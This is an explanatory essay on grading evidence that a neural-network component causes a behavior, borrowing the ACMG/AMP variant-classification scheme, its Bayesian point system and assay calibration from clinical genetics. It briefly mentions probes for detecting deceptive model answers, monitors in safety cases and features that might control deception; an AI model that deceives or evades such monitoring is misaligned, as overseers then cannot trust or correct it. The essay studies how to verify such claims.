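# Grading the evidence that a model component causes a behavior: lessons from clinical genetics

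## Two fields that must decide whether a part causes an outcome

Clinical genetics is the branch of medicine that diagnoses and manages inherited disease. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain what the networks do. People in both fields work with systems that have very many parts, and often suspect that one part causes an outcome they care about. Geneticists have used a shared scheme to grade the evidence for such suspicions since 2015, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that the lack of a shared scheme keeps interpretability findings out of medicine and other safety-critical work.

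### Variants, and what follows when a laboratory calls one disease-causing

A variant is a difference between a person's DNA sequence and a reference sequence, the standard version of the human genome that laboratories use for comparison. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015), which set out the shared scheme, recommended "variant" over "mutation" because many readers take a mutation to be harmful.

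Everyone has millions of variants, and most are harmless. *The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) analysed the genomes of about 905,000 people in a British and an American cohort and found 4.3 to 5.3 million variants in the average genome. About 1.5% of those, or roughly 65,000 to 80,000 per person, had a frequency below 1% in the cohort.

Many variants are harmless partly because they fall outside the protein-coding regions, which make up only about 1% of the genome, according to *Mapping the inter- and intra-genic codon-usage landscape in Homo sapiens*. Others are harmless because people have two copies of most genes, and one working copy is often enough. Even a variant that disables a gene may have no visible effect. *Where genotype is not predictive of phenotype*, a review of why people with apparently dangerous variants can stay healthy, cites an estimate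 that each genome has about 100 variants that really do disable a gene, with about 20 genes disabled in both copies. *DNA Sequence Analysis in Clinical Medicine, Proceeding Cautiously* reports that a typical person carries 24 to 30 variants that ClinVar, a public database, lists as implicated in genetic disease. A typical person does not have that many genetic diseases, so we can't tell from a ClinVar listing alone what a variant will do to the person who carries it.

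Richards and colleagues distinguish a variant that damages a protein from one that is pathogenic, meaning it causes a stated disease. They ask laboratories to name the disease and its pattern of inheritance whenever they call a variant pathogenic. For example, one small deletion is pathogenic for cystic fibrosis, a recessive disease, which means a person normally needs a faulty copy of the gene from each parent to fall ill.

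The label affects the care of both patients and their relatives. Certain variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and Patient.info's *BRCA genes* explains that doctors offer people with such a variant screening to catch cancer early. For some patients who already have breast cancer, a positive result also helps guide surgery and may widen the choice of drugs, according to Susan G. Komen's *Understanding Your Genetic Test Results*. Richards and colleagues expect doctors to act on a report that a variant is pathogenic, which can include ending the surveillance of a family member who lacks the variant. A wrong report can therefore lead to needless treatment for one person and falsely reassure a relative whose risk comes from another gene.

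Often the laboratory cannot tell whether a variant is pathogenic or harmless, so it reports a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), the middle of the five classes that the National Cancer Institute lists from benign to pathogenic. Richards and colleagues say that doctors should not base clinical decisions on a VUS, although extra monitoring may be prudent while the laboratory looks for more evidence. In breast cancer testing, doctors usually treat a VUS much like a negative result, according to Susan G. Komen.

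### Components, and what it means for one to cause a behavior

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, and they vary with the input.

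A layer has two main parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions, so that the vector for a later word can come to reflect an earlier one. Its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

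$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the running total once attention has added its share. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can take out what a single head contributed and let the rest of the computation proceed. They do have to rerun the later layers, though, since those layers take the altered total as their input and their own outputs change as well.

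A component is any part of the network that someone names in a claim, such as an attention head or a single neuron. Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that are each supposed to represent one concept. A circuit is a set of connected components that supposedly carry out a task together.

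In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might have worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To find out, the researchers trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from 30 million features, and traced which features contributed to the answer. They found groups of features that they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The causal claim in this example is that the "Texas" features cause the model to answer "Austin".

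In this setting "cause" has a fairly plain meaning. The behavior would be different if the component's activity were different and the input stayed the same. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $M$ is a numerical measure of the behavior, and $\tilde h_S$ is the activity the researcher substitutes for the component's own. Suppose the model scores "Austin" 5 points above "Sacramento" in the ordinary run and 1 point above it after the replacement. The component's effect is then 4 points.

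Researchers can choose the replacement in several ways. Ablation removes the component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. If the Texas features matter, this should make "Austin" less likely. Activation patching copies activity from one run into another, such as from a prompt about Oakland into the prompt about Dallas, to see whether the answer changes to match. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations at a chosen strength, which could push an unrelated sentence toward Texas.

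Other methods don't change the model's computation. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from the model's activations, such as which state a prompt is about. A feature description is a label that a person or another model gives a feature after reading passages that activate it.

Lindsey and colleagues did something close to patching. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features they had found with an Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

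### Four claims that one sentence can hide

"The Texas features cause the answer" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The weakest version of the claim is that the component carries the information. If a probe can identify the state from activations on prompts it has not seen before, the information is very likely there. But Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use this information, which can be left over from earlier processing. The probe can still be useful, because someone who wants to detect deceptive answers needs a reliable signal but not an explanation of where the deception comes from.

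Showing that the component affects the behavior requires an intervention, and the switch to "Sacramento" is good evidence of that kind. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, concludes from it that the model uses the intermediate step to reach its answer. However, some swaps needed a stronger push than others, all of them cases where the new features stood for something other than a US state. A hard enough push may change an output by a route that the model does not normally use. Conversely, an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the component plays no role, because another part of the network may hold the same information.

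A component can affect a behavior without being specifically responsible for it. Anything that damaged the model's English, for example, would also make "Austin" less likely. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed other features. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it produced words that were not capitals. General damage would be unlikely to produce such systematic errors. A fuller test would add a matched control, a comparison intervention that resembles the real one in every relevant way except the property under test. The control could be to suppress the same number of equally active features that have nothing to do with Texas.

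Barez and colleagues also propose a specificity score, which divides the size of the effect on the target behavior by the sum of the effect sizes on the target and a set of control behaviors. With an effect of 4 on the target and 0.25 on each of four controls, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The score depends on which controls the researcher picks. The Texas features would score high if the controls were French spelling and long division, and much lower if they were questions about Houston. But it is not clear that the Houston questions should count against the claim, since a feature for Texas should affect the model's answers to them.

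The most ambitious claim is that the component, or the circuit it belongs to, is the whole mechanism. By the researchers' own account, this is false for the Dallas prompt, because a "shortcut" from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two-step route. Partial explanations seem to be normal. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioral variance. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they think they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. To prevent a behavior by disabling a known route, one would also need to know about any other routes that produce it.

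Geneticists have to distinguish between similar claims. A variant may damage a protein without causing the disease in question, and a variant that does cause a disease may not be what made a particular patient ill. Richards and colleagues insist that a laboratory should not call a variant pathogenic in one case and withhold the label in another merely because the variant doesn't explain the second person's illness.

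Interpretability papers often slide from one claim to another in their wording. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pilot study that tried to measure this. Annotators took 186 claims from interpretability papers and placed the language of each claim and the method behind it on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks evidence from association through intervention to counterfactuals. They did not place a claim lower because it was hedged, so "may encode" went on the same rung as "encodes", with less confidence recorded in the coding.

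### Readers who cannot repeat the experiment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A developer might argue that a model is safe to release to the public because a monitor watches the component that causes a dangerous behavior. In an audit, people who did not build a system examine it or the claims its developer makes about it. Regulators, customers and auditors can therefore come to rely on a claim about a component without having seen the experiment behind it.

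They can rarely check it by redoing the work. Outsiders often lack access to a company's model, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Reading the published paper is not a reliable substitute. Lan and colleagues explain that the choice of altered prompt in a patching experiment, or of the measure of success, can change which components look important. They also cite two peer-reviewed papers with contradictory explanations of the same network's behavior, which a third paper later reconciled.

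A doctor who orders a genetic test is in much the same position, but can manage because the laboratory reports a class and the reasons for it. Richards and colleagues advise laboratories to omit individual prediction programs' scores from reports, because doctors unfamiliar with the programs are likely to misread them. A grade for a claim about a model component could help readers in the same way, if it were labelled with the specific claim it applies to. There is strong evidence that the Texas features affect the answer, but the evidence points against their being the whole mechanism. A single unlabelled grade would hide that difference. Lan and colleagues, who want common guidelines, also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor.

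### A proposed correspondence

Applying the genetic scheme to model components requires counterparts for its kinds of evidence. The table shows one possible pairing, which still needs to be tested.

| Evidence about a variant | Proposed counterpart for a component | Reason to doubt the match |
|---|---|---|
| Functional assay: a laboratory test of what the variant does to a gene or its product | Intervention: ablation, patching or steering | The altered activations may be unlike any that the model produces by itself |
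| Computational prediction: a program's estimate of whether the variant does damage | Probes and feature descriptions | These show what information is present, while the genetic programs estimate harm |
| Population data: how often the variant occurs in people with and without the disease | Recurrence across inputs, training seeds and models | A component has no fixed address from one model to the next |

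The analogy between interventions and assays seems the easiest to defend, and in one respect interventions are better than assays. Richards and colleagues give more weight to an assay on the patient's tissue than to one on a protein in a dish, because the tissue is closer to the biology in question. An ablation tests the very model the claim is about.

Recurrence is the hardest kind of evidence to carry over from genetics to models. Two laboratories can be sure they are counting the same variant because it has a standard name and position, which model features lack. Two models that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training, may do the same task with different parts, and Barez and colleagues note that even within one training run, the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. A component that fails to recur may therefore still be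 a cause in the model where someone found it. Recurrence across inputs fits better, because a researcher can compare inputs that produce the behavior with inputs that do not, much as a geneticist compares patients with healthy controls.

The table leaves out truth sets, which are collections of variants whose effects on health are already known. Geneticists can check a new kind of evidence against them. Interpretability would need a collection of components whose roles in a behavior are known just as securely. Without one, nobody could say how much weight to give any row of the table.

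## How clinical genetics grades the evidence on a variant

Before 2015, geneticists had plenty of evidence about variants but no common way to weigh it. Garrett, Durkie and colleagues (2020) report in *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes* that diagnostic laboratories used the same kinds of evidence very differently and could reach different classifications as a result. Richards and colleagues also warned that disease databases often contained misclassified variants, some of them from peer-reviewed papers, because many databases did not review the evidence themselves. The same patient could appear in several papers, so a reader who added up the reported cases might count one person more than once.

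In *Guidelines for investigating causality of sequence variants in human disease* (2014), MacArthur and colleagues argued for stricter standards because they feared a growing number of false claims of causality. Every genome contains variants that look damaging, so a researcher who searches a patient's genome for the cause of a disease will usually find a plausible candidate. MacArthur and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh the evidence about the gene as well as the variant.

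For the 2015 guideline, Richards and colleagues asked geneticists what they meant by "likely pathogenic", and the answers varied widely. They defined both "likely pathogenic" and "likely benign" as more than 90% certainty, and admitted that the figure was arbitrary. An earlier cancer guideline had used 95%, but they thought doctors and patients would accept a slightly higher chance of error.

### The 2015 criteria and rules

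Geneticists often call the 2015 guideline the ACMG/AMP guideline, after the two professional bodies that wrote it. ACMG is the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, and AMP is the Association for Molecular Pathology. Their joint working group surveyed more than 100 laboratories in the United States and Canada, and based its criteria on protocols that eleven laboratories shared. Members then tried the scheme on variants they had already classified, to check that it gave the answers they expected. The weights in the 2015 scheme are therefore expert opinion, and most of the work of measuring whether they were right came after geneticists had agreed on the scheme.

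The scheme has 28 criteria, of which 16 count toward a variant being pathogenic and 12 toward it being benign. Each criterion has a default strength, and the table gives an example at each strength.

| Strength | Evidence for pathogenic | Evidence for benign |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | No criterion | More than 5% of gene copies in a large population database have the variant |
| Very strong | The variant should eliminate the gene's product, in a gene where that is a known cause of the disease | No criterion |
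| Strong | A well-established laboratory study shows damage | A well-established laboratory study shows no damage |
| Moderate | The variant is absent from population databases | No criterion |
| Supporting | Several lines of computational evidence point to damage | Several lines of computational evidence point to no effect |

Other criteria use evidence from families. Finding the variant in relatives who also have the disease is supporting evidence, and it can count for more as the number of such relatives grows. Finding the variant in a patient but in neither parent is strong evidence if the patient has the disease, the family has no history of it, and tests confirm that both parents are the biological parents. If the laboratory assumes parentage without testing it, the evidence is moderate.

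Some criteria compare the variant with others that geneticists have already classified. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a missense variant swaps one amino acid for another. If a different DNA change that produces the same swap is already established to cause the disease, that is strong evidence that the variant causes it too. If the established variant puts a different amino acid at the same position, the evidence is moderate.

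A laboratory identifies every criterion that the evidence meets and then looks up the combination. These are some of the rules:

- **Pathogenic:** two strong criteria, or one very strong and one strong.
- **Likely pathogenic:** one strong and one or two moderate criteria, or three moderate.
- **Likely benign:** one strong and one supporting criterion, or two supporting.
- **Benign:** the stand-alone criterion, or two strong.

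A variant is classed as a VUS if it fits none of the combinations or if the evidence on it is contradictory. A lack of evidence that a variant is harmful therefore does not make it benign. Richards and colleagues thought their rules might put more variants in the uncertain class than laboratories had before. They accepted this because they wanted fewer reports that called a variant the cause of a disease without enough evidence.

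A laboratory can use its judgment to raise or lower the strength of a criterion if the data are better or worse than usual. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium that grades genes and variants, also runs expert panels that adapt the criteria to particular genes and diseases. Riggs (2026) counted 76 panels at various stages of development in April 2026, of which 40 were fully approved. *Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria with pilot variant curation* describes one panel's changes for RS1, a gene involved in an inherited eye disease. Of the 28 criteria, the panel kept 6 unchanged, modified 12 and dropped 10 as not applicable.

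### Turning the rules into odds

At a workshop in 2013, most participants preferred a scheme that assigned points to each criterion. Richards and colleagues decided against it because they thought points would imply a quantitative understanding that nobody had. But the combining rules they published turned out to be close to a point system.

Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (2018), asked whether the rules were consistent with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The calculation starts with a prior, the probability that the variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence. Each piece of evidence then has its odds of pathogenicity, the factor by which it multiplies the odds that the variant causes the disease. If the pieces are independent,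 their factors multiply. With $O$ for the combined factor and $p$ for the prior, the probability after all the evidence, called the posterior, is

$$P = \frac{O \times p}{(O-1)\times p + 1}$$

Tavtigian and colleagues needed a number for each strength level to use the formula, and they derived most of the information from the rules. A variant is likely pathogenic if it meets one strong and one moderate criterion, or three moderate criteria. If those combinations carry equal weight, a strong criterion counts as much as two moderate ones. Comparing other rules in the same way makes a moderate criterion count as much as two supporting ones, and a very strong criterion as much as two strong ones. Because the factors multiply, the factor for each level is the square of the factor for the level below. The researchers also tried exponents other than 2, but none made more than one pair of rules agree.

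That fixes the ratios between the levels but not their size. To set the size, Tavtigian and colleagues used a prior of 0.10. They had in mind a laboratory that tests a set of relevant genes, finds about ten variants and expects one of them to be pathogenic. The prior also roughly matched a measured figure for several types of variant in BRCA1 and BRCA2.

A prior of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9, and the 90% certainty required for "likely pathogenic" means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence must multiply the odds by 81. Five of the six rules for "likely pathogenic" require at least the equivalent of six supporting criteria, so each supporting criterion should multiply the odds by the sixth root of 81, or about 2.08. The factor for each stronger level is the square of the one below it, which gives 4.33 for moderate, 18.7 for strong and 350 for very strong.

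Multiplying such numbers by hand is tedious, so in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020), Tavtigian's group replaced them with points that laboratories can add. The points are proportional to the logarithm of the odds. Supporting evidence gets 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8. A total of $n$ points corresponds to odds of about $2.08^n$.

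The 2015 rules fit Bayes' rule surprisingly well, given that the committee that wrote them had not considered it. Sixteen of the 18 combinations of criteria were consistent with the Bayesian model. The more worrying of the two exceptions is the rule that two strong criteria make a variant pathogenic. They are worth 8 points and give a probability of only 0.975, below the model's 0.99 threshold for that class. In the other exception, one very strong and one moderate criterion are worth 10 points and give 0.994, but the 2015 rules call the variant only likely pathogenic.

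The model shows that the experts' rules are mostly consistent with each other. Its figure of 18.7 for how much a "strong" laboratory study multiplies the odds comes from those rules and the chosen prior, not from observations of how often such studies are right, so the model doesn't establish that the figure is accurate. Tavtigian and colleagues acknowledged that four criteria with the same "strong" label might deserve different weights. They suggested testing the weights against data, which the numbers made possible for the first time.

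### Scoring one variant

Suppose a laboratory finds a missense variant in a patient. A well-validated assay shows that the altered protein doesn't work, which is strong evidence (4 points). A prediction program rates the change as damaging, with a score that counts as moderate evidence (2 points). The variant is also extremely rare, which is supporting evidence (1 point).

The total is 7 points. The combined odds are 18.7 × 4.33 × 2.08, or about 168, and the formula gives

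$$P = \frac{168 \times 0.10}{167 \times 0.10 + 1} = \frac{16.8}{17.7} \approx 0.95$$

The variant is likely pathogenic. This example uses weights from later revisions of the guideline. Under the original 2015 weights, the prediction would count as only supporting evidence and the variant's absence from population databases would count as moderate evidence, so the total would still be 7.

The next table shows how the probability changes with the total, always from a prior of 0.10.

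| Total points | Combined odds | Probability of being pathogenic | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Uncertain |
| 3 | 9 | 0.50 | Uncertain |
| 5 | 39 | 0.81 | Uncertain |
| 6 | 81 | 0.90 | Likely pathogenic |
| 7 | 168 | 0.95 | Likely pathogenic |
| 9 | 728 | 0.988 | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | 1,514 | 0.994 | Pathogenic |

The steps between classes are somewhat artificial. A variant with 5 points is in the same class as one with 0, even though it is much closer to one with 6. British laboratories had already begun to grade variants within the uncertain class, and Garrett and colleagues list names for the scores from 1 to 5, running from "ice-cold" to "hot". They recommend that doctors and scientists discuss hot variants in well-studied cancer genes together and consider including them in the patient's report, since new research might soon move such a variant up a class.

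Points also make mistakes easier to catch. In *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, a 2026 talk for geneticists, Laner goes through several misapplied combinations. One had led to a verdict of likely pathogenic on evidence worth at most 2 points, which corresponds to a probability of about one in three that the variant is pathogenic.

### Subtracting the evidence against

Under the 2015 rules, a variant with contradictory evidence is a VUS, but Richards and colleagues did not say how strong the evidence on the weaker side must be to count as a contradiction. Read literally, the rule would let one computer prediction that a variant is harmless cancel very strong evidence that it is harmful.

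In the Bayesian model, evidence that a variant is benign divides the odds that it is pathogenic. In points, supporting evidence that it is benign counts as −1 and strong evidence as −4. Suppose the patient in the worked example has another variant, in a different gene, that already explains the illness. This is supporting evidence that the first variant is benign, so its total falls from 7 to 6, which is just enough for it to remain likely pathogenic. Suppose instead that the first variant is found in a healthy adult, and that everyone with a truly pathogenic variant should have fallen ill in childhood. This is strong evidence that the variant is benign, so its total falls from 7 to 3 and the probability that it is pathogenic falls to 0.50.

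Tavtigian and colleagues considered similar cases, including a variant with one very strong and two moderate pathogenic criteria, which give 12 points. One supporting benign criterion lowers the total to 11. The probability that the variant is pathogenic is still 0.997, so they saw no good reason to call it uncertain.

The 2015 rules classify any variant with a frequency above 5% as benign, regardless of other evidence. This criterion does not fit a Bayesian calculation, in which no finite piece of evidence can settle a question alone. Tavtigian and colleagues left it out of their model and suggested using it to filter out common variants before scoring.

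### What the total takes for granted

A point total corresponds to a given probability only if the prior is right. A prior of 0.10 suits a variant found when a laboratory tests a short list of relevant genes in a patient with symptoms. It is too high for a variant found by chance in a healthy person, and Garrett and colleagues say laboratories should require more points in such cases.

*Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* discusses a more recent estimate that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic. With that prior, the 7 points of the worked example give a probability of 0.89, just short of the threshold for likely pathogenic. With a prior of 1%, they give 0.63. The 4.41% figure is an average, and the proportion in a particular gene may be much higher or lower. The 2020 paper on points lists this dependence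 on the prior as one of the weaknesses of its system, because a user who only adds up points never sees the prior.

The other assumption is that the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a laboratory has one strong piece of evidence, which is worth 4 points and gives a probability of 0.675. If the laboratory counts it twice under different names, the total rises to 8 points and the probability to 0.975 without any new evidence.

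A laboratory can easily count the same evidence twice by accident. Many prediction programs use similar inputs, so Richards and colleagues let a laboratory count all their results only as one piece of evidence. Garrett and colleagues, who wrote for a network that includes every diagnostic genetics laboratory in the UK and Ireland, also listed pairs of criteria that a laboratory may not combine. For example, a variant that eliminates the gene's product gets no extra credit from a prediction program, because such programs often take the type of variant into account. A laboratory may count both a program's prediction and a test of protein function, as in the worked example. But if the test measures splicing, the step in which the cell cuts and joins the gene's message, the laboratory must treat the prediction as part of the test result.

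These rules are an imperfect fix for the model, because two criteria may overlap without being redundant. A laboratory that must either count the second one fully or ignore it will be somewhat wrong either way. Anyone adding up evidence about a model component would face the same difficulty, since an ablation and an activation patch on the same attention head, run on the same prompts, are hardly independent.

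### The draft of version 4

ACMG, AMP, ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists are working on version 4 of the guideline, which will replace the 2015 version. Version 4 keeps the five classes (ACMG, 2025) but officially adopts points. Some expert panels have already switched to points. The panel for TP53, a gene in which certain variants greatly raise the risk of several cancers, did so partly in anticipation of the new standard, as it explains in *A quantitative, Bayesian-informed approach to gene-specific variant classification*.

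The draft also replaces much of the laboratory's free judgment with flow diagrams. Take a nonsense variant, which puts a stop signal in the middle of a gene. Under the 2015 guideline, a laboratory reads a list of warnings about such variants and decides for itself what to do about them. ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a set of notes by software developers on an early draft, describes a new procedure in which the points depend on the answers to a series of questions. The laboratory determines whether the stop signal is far enough from the end of the gene for the cell to destroy the message, whether the cell could start the protein at another place, and whether all the medically relevant versions of the protein include this stretch of the gene.

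Some criteria lose weight. According to Laner, the drafters are reviewing whether the "reputable source" criterion is appropriate, which gives credit for another laboratory's verdict even when the evidence behind it is unavailable. In the early draft that the ELLA developers describe, rarity no longer earns points by itself, although some other criteria require it. The variant in the worked example would therefore drop from 7 points to 6. A variant that is too common for its disease still loses points. It loses 1 point if its frequency slightly exceeds the expected one and 6 if the excess is tenfold.

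ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft format for recording version 4 classifications, groups the evidence into observations of people, facts about the location in the genome, and functional and predictive data. It adds the scores within each group, up to a maximum, which limits how much any one kind of evidence can contribute. In ClinGen's example, a variant linked to hearing loss earns 2.5 points from one set of patients and 3 from another, and a cap reduces the total from 5.5 to 5. The format also requires a full statement of the claim being graded, including the variant, the disease, the gene, the pattern of inheritance and how often people with the variant fall ill.

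The draft divides the uncertain class into three grades: low (0 or 1 point), mid (2 or 3) and high (4 or 5). With a prior of 0.10, the low grade covers probabilities of pathogenicity from 10% to about 19%, and the high grade from about 68% to 81%. Patients with a low or high VUS currently get the same label, though a high VUS is more likely than not to be pathogenic.

The cut-offs on the benign side have also changed, and they were never uniform. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants*, for example, used different cut-offs from the RS1 panel's. All four sets of cut-offs in the table put uncertain variants at no more than 5 points, likely pathogenic ones at 6 to 9 and pathogenic ones at 10 or more.

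| Point system | Benign | Likely benign | Lowest uncertain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS1 panel, after the 2020 paper | −7 or below | −6 to −1 | 0 |
| Garrett and colleagues | −6 or below | −5 to −1 | 0 |
| BRCA2–PALB2 study | −7 or below | −6 to −2 | −1 |
| Version 4 draft | −4 or below | −3 to −1 | 0 |

A variant with −4 points is benign under the version 4 draft and likely benign under the other three systems. This is mainly because the draft raised the limit for "benign" from about a 0.1% probability of causing disease to 1%, according to Laner. At −4 points, the probability is about 0.6%. The cutoff for "benign" in the older systems is either −6 or −7 because of rounding. At −6 points, the probability is about 0.14%, which Garrett and colleagues round down to 0.1%.

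A single supporting criterion is now enough to classify a variant as "likely benign", whereas the 2015 rules required two. A variant starts with a 10% prior probability of being pathogenic, which is the upper limit for likely benign, so even weak evidence that it is benign lowers the probability below that limit. Some of the geneticists who tested the draft thought this was too little evidence for the label.

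Version 4 has taken longer than planned; the ELLA developers expected it in 2024. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) described a last pilot, open to all interested members of the community, before the final stages of development. That pilot began on 14 July 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). The page's entries run to 24 July and include no final release. ClinGen warns users that its version 4 calculator is not for clinical use. While version 4 remains a draft, laboratories have the 2015 guideline and its later amendments for reporting to patients.

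### Whether the gene causes the disease at all

A point total or combination of criteria means little if the gene has nothing to do with the disease. The 2015 rules therefore apply only to genes with a definitive role in a Mendelian disorder, a disease that variants in a single gene can cause. Richards and colleagues did not intend the rules for discovering new disease genes.

ClinGen has a separate scheme for grading the link between a gene and a disease. Its panels review genetic evidence from patients and experimental evidence from laboratories, and rate the link as definitive, strong, moderate or limited. They rate it as disputed or refuted if later evidence has called it into question. A link becomes definitive only after repeated findings have held up over time.

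The order matters partly because some criteria for variants depend on facts about the gene. The very strong criterion applies only where losing the gene's product is a known cause of the disease. In Richards and colleagues' examples, a variant that eliminates the product of CFTR would probably be pathogenic for cystic fibrosis, a recessive disease. The same type of variant in one copy of MYH7 would not, by itself, count as pathogenic for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease, because altered proteins cause that disease rather than missing ones. ClinGen grades this kind of fact too, and Riggs describes a scheme for grading whether losing or gaining an entire copy of a gene causes disease.

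The prior also depends on the gene. A 10% chance that a variant causes the patient's disease makes sense only if the laboratory is looking at genes that can cause that disease. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that a gene causes the disease. Even if an assay and a prediction program show beyond doubt that a variant ruins the protein, the probability that the variant causes the disease can't exceed 50%, because neither kind of evidence bears on the gene's role. Evidence from patients could support the claims about both the gene and the variant, but the laboratory must not count the same families twice, once for each claim.

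Claims about model components can be nested in the same way. If researchers are only half sure that their test prompts measure deception, they can be at most half sure that a feature controlling the answers to those prompts also controls deception, no matter how clean the ablation is.

Under current plans, version 4 will include the gene's grade in the classification of its variants. Laner stresses that diagnosing the patient is a further step, which the ACMG/AMP scheme does not cover. For example, a person with one faulty and one working copy of the gene for a recessive disease may be ill for some other reason.

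## How genetics measures what each kind of evidence is worth

The point system sets the threshold for strong evidence at odds of pathogenicity of 18.7. To find out which assays and prediction programs meet it, geneticists calibrate them. They run each test on a truth set, a collection of variants already known to be pathogenic or benign, and compare how often each result occurs in the two groups. If an abnormal result is 20 times as common among the pathogenic variants as among the benign ones, its odds of pathogenicity are 20 and it counts as strong evidence.

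### Functional assays

The 2015 guideline counted any "well-established" assay as strong evidence, without giving laboratories much detail on which assays qualified. ClinGen's expert panels later set very different requirements, and disagreements about assays became a major reason why laboratories classified the same variant differently. Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, advised laboratories to assume that an assay is worth nothing until its results on known variants show otherwise. They recommended four steps:

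1. State how variants in the gene cause the disease, for example by stopping the protein from working or by making it overactive.
2. Decide which types of assay could detect that kind of change.
3. Check how well a particular laboratory's version of the assay separates known pathogenic variants from known benign ones.
4. Apply the assay's result to the new variant, at the strength that those checks support.

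Under this procedure, the strength of the evidence does not depend on the type of assay or the kind of laboratory that runs it. This departs from the 2015 advice to give more weight to tests on a patient's own tissue. Such tissue also contains the patient's other variants, which makes it harder to attribute an abnormal result to one of them. Normal results can also mislead, because a variant may damage a function that the assay does not measure.

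Brnich and colleagues calculate the odds of pathogenicity for an assay result as

$$\text{odds} = \frac{P_2 \times (1-P_1)}{(1-P_2) \times P_1}$$

Here $P_1$ is the proportion of pathogenic variants among all controls, and $P_2$ is the proportion among controls that gave a particular result, such as "abnormal". The formula divides the odds of pathogenicity after seeing the result by the odds before, which corrects for the mix of controls. If 90 of 100 controls are pathogenic, about 90% of those with an abnormal result will be pathogenic even if the assay is useless. The formula then gives a ratio of 1, which means the result provides no evidence.

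A heart study provides a real example. O'Neill, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification*, studied SCN5A, the gene for a sodium channel in heart cells. Variants that disable the channel can cause Brugada syndrome, a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of sudden death. The assay measures the electric current through the channel in cells that have a given variant. Its reported accuracy on 49 control variants corresponds to these counts:

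| | Abnormal result | Normal result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 pathogenic controls | 23 | 1 |
| 25 benign controls | 1 | 24 |

For an abnormal result, $P_1$ is 24/49 and $P_2$ is 23/24, so

$$\text{odds} = \frac{23/24 \times 25/49}{1/24 \times 24/49} \approx 24$$

The odds for an abnormal result are above 18.7, so it is strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic. For a normal result, $P_2$ is 1/25 and the odds are about 0.043. That is low enough to be strong evidence that a variant is benign, though the researchers cautiously counted it as moderate.

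### Why an assay needs about eleven controls

An assay with few controls may give the right result for all of them by luck. The formula is also undefined when there are no errors, because $P_2$ is then 1 and the denominator is zero. Brnich and colleagues therefore add one imaginary misclassified variant to each group of results.

Suppose an assay gives the right result for five pathogenic and five benign controls. With one imaginary benign variant added to the abnormal group, $P_2$ is 5/6. Since $P_1$ is 1/2, the odds are 5, just above the 4.33 required for moderate evidence. With four controls of each kind, the odds would be 4, which counts only as supporting evidence. Brnich and colleagues set the minimum for moderate evidence at 11 controls, which allows for one unclear result. To claim more than moderate strength, a laboratory needs a formal statistical analysis.

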